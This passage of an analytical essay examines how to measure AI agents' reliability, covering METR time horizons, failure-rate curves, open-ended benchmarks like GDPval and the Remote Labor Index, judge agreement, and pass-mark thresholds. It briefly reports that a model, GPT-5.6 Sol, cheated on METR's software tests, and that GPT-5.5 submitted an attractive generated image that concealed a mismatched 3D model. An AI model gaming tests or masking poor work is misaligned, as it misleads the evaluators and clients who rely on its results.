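The easiest prediction to test is that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Ord compared the two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, on the same original task suite, and Mythos Preview on a later suite of 228 tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
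|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

Ord regarded the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as within the margin of error, which was reasonable for one model. But the prediction was too high for all five models, and for Opus 4.5 it was more than three times the actual figure. These agents are less dependable on shorter tasks than their half-lives suggest.

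One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant throughout each task, but its 50% horizon over all the tasks is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks lower its success rate even at short lengths. On 12-hour tasks it succeeds 30% of the time, whereas a single half-life of 3 hours would predict 6%, because nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

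METR's data suggest that tasks of similar length vary widely in difficulty for an AI agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks the agent can do and only partly luck, so second tries help less than they would if failures were due to luck alone.

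The ratio also depends on how the curve is fitted. METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off one curve, so a ratio of 0.09 is equivalent to a fitted *β* of about 0.6. Choosing the tasks or fitting the curve slightly differently could give another ratio from nearly the same runs. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's older data and got a *β* of 1.11 for GPT-5, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.29, much closer to Ord's 0.32 than to METR's 0.18. METR corrected a mistake in its own fitting in March 2026, which may explain part of the difference.

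### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Fergus Hamilton, another researcher, tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last:

S(t) = 0.5^[(t/h)^k]

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found values of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and significantly below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

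For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a *k* of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 2 hours 25 minutes. The half-life model gives 5 hours 9 minutes, which is further from the 3 hours 6 minutes measured for Mythos Preview. At 99%, the half-life model predicts a horizon of 14 minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 predicts about 50 seconds. Ord also notes that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, yet gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain", and he is right, because curves that look almost the same where data is plentiful can differ enormously at the success rates many businesses need.

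Zhao objects that a curve of success against length can't show what happens within a task. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, the failure rate for the whole set appears to fall with length even though it is constant within each task. A Weibull *k* of 0.6 could therefore come from mixing easy and hard tasks.

Repeated runs can show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks, even if some tasks are far harder than others. Two successes in a row should be rarer than that if the rate falls during a task, and more common if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the evidence pointed to a rising rate.

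Figures that Zhao cites from Alfredo Merlet Echavarría show the same pattern. Under the half-life model's constant failure rate, the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding should be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In METR's data, it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. Agents are therefore more consistent across runs than the model implies, even though they are less dependable on shorter tasks.

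A rising rate could mean that errors accumulate, as when an agent builds on a wrong assumption from the first hour, or that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI. METR's data can't separate these explanations because no task appears at several lengths. The result is also fragile, since it disappeared in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, and it depends on the assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, so the work needs an independent check. The objection to inferring a falling failure rate directly from the curve seems correct and doesn't depend on any of this.

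METR explains that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The original suite had 66 tasks of under a minute. An agent with a 99% success rate would have about an even chance of getting all 66 right in one attempt at each, so its score would often match that of an agent that never fails.

### People and agents as tasks get longer

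The available data suggest that people's success rate falls more slowly than AI agents' as tasks get longer. METR's testers succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but Ord notes that their success rate was still above 20%. Hamilton's fit gives a *k* of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 for agents.

Suppose, for example, that a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Under Hamilton's values, the agent has an 84% chance of success on tasks a tenth as long, and the person has a 74% chance. On tasks ten times as long, about a month's work, the agent's chance is 6% and the person's is 20%. Which of them does better could therefore depend on the length of the tasks in the test, so a human-level bar for long work would have to specify that length.

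The human curve may be flatter because people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Ord points out that combining people of different ability could also flatten the curve on its own, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can. The testers also had an incentive to give up, which makes their results hard to interpret. A fair comparison would have the same people repeat tasks of several lengths, with enough pay to keep them trying, but METR's data include no such trials.

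A cost comparison also suggests that people make better use of a larger budget than AI models do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 in labour for each 1% improvement. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. The AI was better value only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The best two models improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. *ALE-Bench* found a similar pattern in programming contests, where models did best when time was short. However, the speedrun is only one project, and the agents started from a version that people had already improved many times.

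Repairing errors may matter even more outside METR's tests. Few of METR's tasks heavily penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including irreversible mistakes and limited resources. Each extra point lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what task length would predict. The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, so they may not be stuck on messy work, but a time horizon from METR's suite probably overstates what they can do on such work now.

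### The end of the scale

To estimate a model's time horizon, testers need both tasks it completes and tasks it fails, and METR has been running out of tasks that models fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) reported that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

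The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's result the next month was barely usable too, but because it depended on how METR treated the model's cheating. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours is well within the suite's range, so it is probably more reliable than the 16-hour figure.

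On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach tasks that take a working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2027, two years earlier than the central estimate that Kwa and colleagues published in 2025.

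Even if those second-hand figures are right, they provide little information about consistency. If a working week is 40 hours and Astra completes tasks of that length half the time, its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes under the half-life model and about two minutes under the Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6.

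## Open-ended work with no answer key

A task is open-ended when it has no single correct answer, so somebody has to judge the result. Much paid work is like this, including designing a logo, writing a market report and laying out a kitchen. Even a short task can be hard to check. Planning a research project might take only an afternoon, yet no program can check whether the plan is any good. Moving a large program from one programming language to another can take a person months, but it is easy to tell whether an AI agent has succeeded by running the old version's test suite on the new one.

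METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program can score, and the time a task takes a person seems to predict its difficulty for AI less well on other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update on how well AI agents do real freelance projects, grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional. The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The agents could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The best agent succeeded on under 16% of projects, so the pattern could still change as models improve.

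### Three ways of judging the work

Researchers have tried three main ways of judging work that has no answer key. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals compared AI work with a colleague's work without knowing which was which. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version of a freelance project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results.

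| Design | Work | Judges | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | Professionals in the same occupation | 47.6% as good or better in 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1); about 74% for the best model in a later update |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote | 15.8% acceptable in July 2026 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Review by the original authors | Two research questions | Authors of papers on the same questions | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 in 2026 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

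In October 2025, GPT-5 beat the human professional in 39% of GDPval comparisons but produced acceptable work on only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, whereas the freelance projects include a lot of animation, architecture and 3D design. Someone who cited only one of these benchmarks could truthfully describe GPT-5 as close to human level or far from it, depending on which one they chose.

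### Side by side with a professional

The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and based the tasks on their own work. Other people in the same occupation then read each request and ranked the unlabelled results. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding wasn't perfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

A model that scores 50% on GDPval is slightly worse than the professionals it is compared with, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good accountants tied on a fifth of their tasks and split the rest evenly, each would match or beat the other 60% of the time, so a model would need to score 60% to be as good as either of them.

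A narrow loss and a disaster also count the same in the score. Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost. The raters most often judged the work usable but not as good as the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including about 3% for catastrophic mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so on these ratings no more than about 18% of its work was unusable and no more than about 2% contained a catastrophic mistake. The paper has no matching figures for the professionals, who presumably also turned in some bad work.

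Even losses that aren't dangerous take time, because someone has to find them. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals. But when Patwardhan and colleagues added the time an expert would need to review each result and redo the ones that lost, using the model was only 1.12 times as fast as doing everything by hand. Reviewing took an average of 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for doing the task. Even if every deliverable were good enough, an expert who kept checking them all would work less than four times as fast. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test how well people and AI do together, instead of only comparing one with the other. That test is more useful for work that a person will review anyway.

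GDPval also leaves out much of what makes work open-ended. Each prompt contains the full context, and graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed to know. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession. GDPval is therefore more informative about how well AI carries out a precise brief than about how well it decides what the brief should be.

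### What a client would accept

The projects in the Remote Labor Index come mostly from the freelance platform Upwork. Each includes a client's brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's version of the work. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as satisfying the brief at least as well as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

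The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, only partly because the models were better. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project, whereas Fable 5 could spend $150, work for up to 24 hours and use professional design software. A second agent also criticised its work so that it could make corrections. Providing these extra resources is a fair way to find out what a system can do, but the rise doesn't measure how much the models alone improved.

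Nobody knows what score a human would get either, because no second freelancer attempted the same briefs. The professionals' versions are samples of past work, and the researchers cut 550 projects down to 240, partly by removing unsuitable ones. A typical freelancer would surely fail some of the briefs when judged against a specialist's finished work, so human level on this benchmark is below 100%.

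The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent that opened the files and assessed them as a client would. It adjusted the agent to match the human verdicts on earlier models, but the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people had accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The agent still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer see which of two versions is better, but it would be useless for deciding whether a system had reached a fixed pass mark such as 10%.

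In one project, the client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, along with a crude, untextured 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. A careless judge who looked only at the picture would have been impressed and missed the mismatch.

### Reviewed by the people who know the problem

Kirgis and colleagues chose two questions that their reviewers had spent months on. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model has changed too much for its predictions to be trustworthy. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further computing credits, and web access.

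The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the human researchers' own, and a few minor findings interested the reviewers. But both papers were clear rejections. One agent tried a handful of signals that might reveal a change in the data and concluded from their failure that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

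The agents' poor decisions did more damage than their poor technique. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, often for the same faults the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. The 182-page paper that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote for Mollick has a similar fault.

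Reviewer bias probably didn't decide the result, although the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance either. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

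The study is weaker as a comparison with people, because nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days to answer it, and a good researcher might also have failed. Two questions are too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed, and newer models have appeared since. The study does show that an agent can complete every technical step of a project and still not produce research that an expert would want.

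### How far judges agree

On GDPval, a grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is one minus the gap between their verdicts. It averaged 70.8% between human graders and 65.7% between an automated grader and the human graders. On a model that wins about half its comparisons, two graders tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the automated grader's margin over chance was about a quarter smaller than the human graders' margin.

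Agreement was much higher on the Remote Labor Index, at 94.4%, but mostly because nearly all the work was unacceptable. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The real judges certainly did better than chance, because random voting would have given only about 0.3% of projects the two votes they needed. When judges compared two AI versions of a project and could call them even, agreement fell to 56.9%, although they preferred different versions only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall too, as AI work gets more complex.

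Expert reviewers of research also disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of those accepted would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company that submits twenty AI-written papers and announces the one that was accepted has therefore shown very little.

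Disagreement limits how high a pass mark can be. Suppose that each judge independently has a probability *a* of being right about whether a piece of work is acceptable. Two judges agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If judges agree 71% of the time, *a* is about 82%. A single judge would then accept only 82% of the work from a system that always did acceptable work, so no system could be expected to reach a pass mark of 90%. With a majority vote of three judges, the same system would score 92%. A score of 99% would require eleven judges per piece of work. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per judge, they would spend about 20 hours in total assessing a task that took a professional about seven.

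This calculation assumes that every disagreement is somebody's mistake. Some disagreements are about taste, and adding more judges won't settle whether a logo is too plain. Whether the disagreements come from mistakes or taste, it helps to have the same panel judge professionals' work. If the panel accepts 85% of that work, a system that also scores 85% has done as well as the professionals, and nobody needs to know how much of the other 15% was bad work and how much was bad judging.

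The number of tasks also limits how exact a bar can be. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, lists no margin of error for the share of acceptable projects. If the 240 projects are a fair sample of such work, the margin on Fable 5's 15.8% is nearly five points either way. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported an earlier score of 16.1%, when judges had assessed only 218 projects. If the other 22 had all failed, the score would have been 14.6%, so those projects would have decided whether it met a 15% pass mark.

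### Full marks and partial credit

The scoring rule can change a result even more than the judges do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. That score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. Another published score on the benchmark, 20.6%, counts only tasks completed in full. Because the two scores follow different rules, the three-and-a-half-fold difference between them does not measure how much agents improved.

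A single agent could get both scores. Suppose every task has five equally weighted parts, and an agent has an independent 72.6% chance of getting each part right. It would earn 72.6% with partial credit but complete only about 20% of the tasks. If it instead completed some tasks perfectly and got nothing right on the rest, the two scores would be identical. Converting one score into the other therefore requires the results for each task.

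Partial credit helps developers see progress before an agent can finish any task, and it helps users who plan to finish the work themselves. But it is a poor basis for a consistency threshold. An agent that cancels a customer's flight and then fails to book the new one has done half the job and left the customer worse off.

### Several days of remote work

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI can learn a job from a colleague or deal with a client who changes his mind. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" that could include both. A judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely, using a web browser and video calls. For example, the judge might train the system as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The system passes if it does the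 work as well as a skilled human.

The judge can set any job and doesn't reveal it beforehand, so developers can't tune their systems to it. A skilled person can also do the same days of work, which would supply the human baseline that the freelance projects lack. Of the tests described here, Ng's is the closest to what most people seem to mean by AGI.

However, Ng doesn't specify how many judges or jobs to use, how to choose the skilled human, or how often the system has to succeed. These choices would largely determine the result. A system that could do 60% of the jobs judges might set would have a 60% chance of passing if it had to do one, but only a 0.6% chance if it had to do ten in a row. Different judges would also set different jobs, so two companies could both claim to have passed even if their systems had done nothing comparable. Ng writes that it would be good if every system failed,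 because this would reduce hype. That is a reason for Ng not to choose the judges, just as a company's hope of passing is a reason for the company not to choose them.

### Consistency when good answers differ

When a question has one right answer, a tester can measure consistency by asking it repeatedly and counting the correct replies. This doesn't work for open-ended work such as designing a house. Two good architects will draw different houses from the same brief, and one good architect might draw different houses on different days. Scoring the drawings by how similar they are would penalise variety that clients don't mind.

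A better definition of consistency for judged work is the share of attempts at the same task that independent judges accept, reported with the worst attempt. Independent judges have no stake in the system, don't know who or what did the work, and vote without consulting each other.

Suppose a town council has an agent write five separate reports on whether to keep its swimming pool open. Three judges assess whether each report could go to the councillors without correction, and a report passes if at least two of them say it could.

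| Report | Recommendation | Votes to accept | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the pool and raise prices | 3 | None |
| 2 | Close it and pay for buses to the next town's pool | 3 | None |
| 3 | Keep it with shorter hours | 2 | Says little about staff |
| 4 | Keep it and raise prices | 3 | None |
| 5 | Close it | 0 | Invents a repair bill |

The agent's acceptance rate is 80%, and its worst report could have led to a pool being closed over a repair bill that didn't exist. Comparing the recommendations would have been misleading, since reports 2 and 5 both favour closure but only report 2 is sound. Under this definition, an agent that wrote report 5 five times would score zero.

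The definition does less well with reports 1 and 2. The judges accepted both, but a council that ran the agent only once would keep or close its pool depending on which report it got. If the decision is close, a good report should make that clear, so the judges should reject any report that presents it as obvious. The tester should also publish how often the accepted reports conflict. To find out whether the conflict is the agent's fault, the tester could ask several human consultants the same question. If they are just as divided, the agent is no less consistent than the profession.

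Five attempts are also very few, since four acceptances out of five are compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. A tester therefore needs many questions as well as repeated attempts at each. The worst attempt is even less informative about rare but serious errors. If an agent invents a repair bill in one report out of a hundred, a set of five reports has a 5% chance of including an invented bill, while a set of fifty has a 39% chance. Because the worst attempt tends to get worse as the number of attempts grows, a comparison is fair only if every system and every professional gets the same number.

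Requiring all five reports to pass is risky because judges make errors. If a panel of three is right 92% of the time, as in the calculation above, an agent whose reports were all acceptable would have all five accepted only about 65% of the time. It would be fairer to require the agent's reports to pass as often as those of professionals who write the same number for the same panel.

Testers could start with existing data. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every GDPval task and had three people grade each result, but their headline score averages all nine verdicts. Testers could use the same verdicts to count the tasks on which all three attempts were good enough, and to compare the weakest attempt with the professional's work. Adding a human baseline would cost more, because several professionals would have to do each task, or one would have to do it several times without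 copying earlier answers.

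## How consistent is consistent enough

An agent that gets 95% of refunds right may be good enough for a small shop but useless to a pension fund. A test can measure the success rate, but someone has to choose the pass mark. They could set it at the human success rate, base it on the losses that failures cause, borrow a standard from engineering, or hire experts to look for a failure. These methods can give very different answers for the same system and job.

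### Matching human error rates

The obvious threshold is to require that the system fail no more often than people do, but the human failure rate is often hard to measure and varies greatly with the work. METR's professionals, for example, rarely failed at tasks of a few seconds but often failed at the longer ones. Many mistakes also go unrecorded. Waymo, a self-driving car company, cites a US government estimate that 32% of crashes that injure someone are never reported to the police.

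Where experts have to judge the answer, their disagreements can help set the standard. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) deals with software that detects seizures in newborns. Each expert in turn serves as the reference, and the researchers measure how much the other experts differ in how well they match it. They use the smallest of these differences as the limit on how far the software may fall short.

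The paper also examines a looser test, which the software passes if two confidence intervals (the ranges of values that fit the data) overlap. One interval is for agreement among the experts, and the other is for the software's agreement with the experts' majority view. Less data makes both intervals wider and an overlap more likely, so a developer could improve the software's chances of passing by testing it on fewer babies.

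Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. An ordinary comparison can't show this, since finding no difference may only mean that the study was too small. In a non-inferiority test, researchers set the margin beforehand, and the new treatment passes only if the confidence interval for its shortfall stays within that margin. Less data makes passing harder because it widens the interval.

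*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) applies the method to an AI model and gives the example of a trial in children with pneumonia. The trial's researchers would accept a lower dose or shorter course of antibiotic if it did worse by less than 8 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the treatment passed. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) applies the same logic to AI agents that work out what a piece of software does. An agent passes if the data rule out a score more than one point below that of top human experts on a scale of understanding.

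Suppose a tax office's clerks answer 90% of letters correctly, and the office would accept an agent up to 5 points worse. It wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing an agent that gets only 85% right, and an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the clerks. These are common error rates in medical trials. The number of letters that each side has to answer is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 565

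where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the two error rates. Other margins give very different numbers.

| True success rate of both sides | Margin | Attempts per side (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | 140 |
| 90% | 5 points | 565 |
| 90% | 1 point | 14,100 |
| 99% | 1 point | 1,550 |

If each task took a person a 40-hour week, 565 attempts would require 22,600 hours of human work for the baseline alone. An agent that is better than the clerks can be tested with fewer letters. If its true accuracy is 93%, about 190 per side are enough. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) makes the general point that tight margins and small expected differences both require much larger samples.

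Tests of AI agents are often far too small to show whether an agent meets a consistency threshold. *Stateful CARS* (2026) checked whether a modified agent did worse than the original by more than a 10-point margin, using six sets of runs on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The 90 pairs of runs weren't 90 independent comparisons, because they repeated the same 15 tasks. Four of the six sets failed only because their confidence intervals were wider than the margin. In two sets with the same model and settings, the score moved by 13 points in opposite directions. The paper estimates that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

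The choice of margin is also partly arbitrary. *CrownGen* (2025), which compares dental crowns designed with and without AI, uses a 5-point margin, although dental trials commonly allow 10 to 15. The researchers chose it before the analysis and wanted to be cautious, but another team could have defended 10. A margin in percentage points also becomes looser as people get better at the task. A 5-point margin lets the agent make 1.5 times as many mistakes as clerks who get 90% right, and six times as many as clerks who get 99% right. When failures are rare, a ratio makes more sense, such as no more than 1.5 times the human failure rate.

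An AI model can match the human error rate exactly and still pose a different risk. If bookkeepers at 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule, about ten firms will get it wrong. If all 1,000 firms instead use the same AI model, and it has a 1% chance of misreading the rule in the same way everywhere, usually no firm will get it wrong, but occasionally all of them will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a tax authority can correct ten returns much more easily than a thousand.

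### Weighing the cost of failure

A second approach ignores people's error rates and asks when the system is worth using. If a success is worth V, a failure costs L and the system succeeds with probability *p*, the average gain per task is pV − (1 − p)L. Using the system unattended is better than not doing the task at all only if

p > L / (V + L)

Suppose an agent approves invoices, and each correct decision saves a company $10. If a mistake costs $90, nine times as much, the agent has to be right more than 90% of the time to save money overall. If a mistake costs $990, 99 times as much, its accuracy has to be above 99%.

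Human review lowers the consistency required. Suppose a reviewer costs $1 per invoice and catches nine in ten mistakes, and a mistake she catches costs only the lost saving.

| Cost of a mistake | Success rate needed without review | Success rate needed with review | Success rate above which review stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 90% | 53% | 98.8% |
| $990 | 99% | 92% | 99.9% |

When a mistake costs $90, the company should keep its reviewer until the agent is right nearly 99% of the time. At 95%, the company gains $5 per invoice with the agent alone and about $8 with the reviewer as well. The last column matters because a company could easily take the 90% to mean that it can dismiss her.

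This supports Rabanser and colleagues' recommendation that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. They think AI coding assistants have become popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer approves the code before it takes effect.

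Estimates of V should include the full cost of each success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this cost has to cover failed attempts, recovery and review. If each of an agent's attempts costs $5 to run and $20 to check, and half of them succeed, a usable result costs $50 on average.

The formula also assumes that the task would otherwise be left undone, but most companies would pay someone to do it. Suppose a clerk gets 97% of the invoices right and costs $4 per invoice. If each mistake costs $90, she earns the company an average of $3 per invoice. An agent with negligible running costs would beat that at any success rate above 93%, so the company could reasonably accept an agent that makes more mistakes than the clerk.

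The people who bear an agent's mistakes might want a higher bar for consistency than the company using it. If the agent wrongly rejects an invoice, the company keeps what it saves by using the agent, but a small supplier goes unpaid. A company that counts only its own losses will set the bar too low.

L is also hard to estimate when a few failures cause most of the damage, a pattern Pan and colleagues consider common for AI agents. If 999 mistakes in 1,000 cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million, the average mistake costs about $1,010 and the agent needs to be right 99% of the time. But a company that looked at its first 500 mistakes would have a 61% chance of seeing only the $10 ones, in which case it would estimate L at $10 and conclude that being right 50% of the time was enough.

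### Borrowing engineering standards

Engineers in other fields have set limits on failure, some of them very strict. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

That target doesn't cover minor failures such as late departures or broken reading lights. It would be far stricter than anything we ask of professionals if it applied to all of an agent's mistakes. Limiting it to catastrophes would require someone to define a catastrophe for an agent that answers letters or edits a database. Measuring a failure rate also requires a unit of use. Pan and colleagues suggest counting miles, hours of work or uses of a tool, depending on the system, but they note that records of AI failures rarely include any such count. Without one, nobody can convert a list of incidents into a failure rate.

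Aircraft designers can also use backups. If three components each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Copies of one AI model tend to fail together, so adding copies helps much less. The Federal Aviation Administration also requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, which today's AI agents don't do.

Evidence about an agent also stops applying when the agent changes. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that a self-modifying system keeps as a repair that somebody has to check before relying on the system again. An agent that updates itself every night would never build up a billion hours of evidence about one version.

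A more useful practice to borrow is setting different limits for different kinds of failure. A shop might allow its refund agent one rude reply in 100, one wrong payment in 1,000 and one leak of a customer's card details in ten million. These numbers are illustrative, and the shop would need to weigh costs to choose its own. But with separate limits, thousands of polite replies could not make up for a leak.

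### Searching for failures

Demis Hassabis described a fourth approach in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz at Google's developer conference in May 2025. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that AI systems weren't consistent enough to count as fully general, because anyone could find an obvious flaw within minutes. With AGI, finding one should take "a couple of months for maybe a team of experts". VentureBeat reported the same remark. He meant consistency across tasks, and his examples of flaws were failing at some high-school mathematics and being unable to play a simple game.

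Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, proposed a similar two-stage test in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind: The Podcast. The system must first match typical human performance on every test in a large set, perhaps thousands. A team that may examine the system's internal workings then gets a month or two to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If they find one, the system isn't AGI. If they don't, Legg would accept that it is for most practical purposes. He had described the idea earlier to Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, but without a time limit.

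Legg's test is for what he calls minimal AGI, which only has to do what people typically can. Hassabis wants AGI to match the range of what the best human minds have done, and he named Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. A system could therefore pass Legg's test long before Hassabis would call it AGI.

Neither man specified who would do the searching, how many of them there would be, or what makes a hole obvious, and the result could depend heavily on all three. Ten people working full time for two months would spend about 3,300 hours. If holes in a system turn up at random, and finding one takes 3,300 hours on average, that search would still find nothing 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that a hole takes at least that long to find on average, the organisers would need about 10,000 hours of searching without finding one, or thirty people for two months.

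The searchers also need an incentive to find holes. A bounty for each confirmed hole would be better than a flat fee, which would pay them even if they did nothing. The system's developer shouldn't choose the team, but it would have to cooperate for the team to look inside the system.

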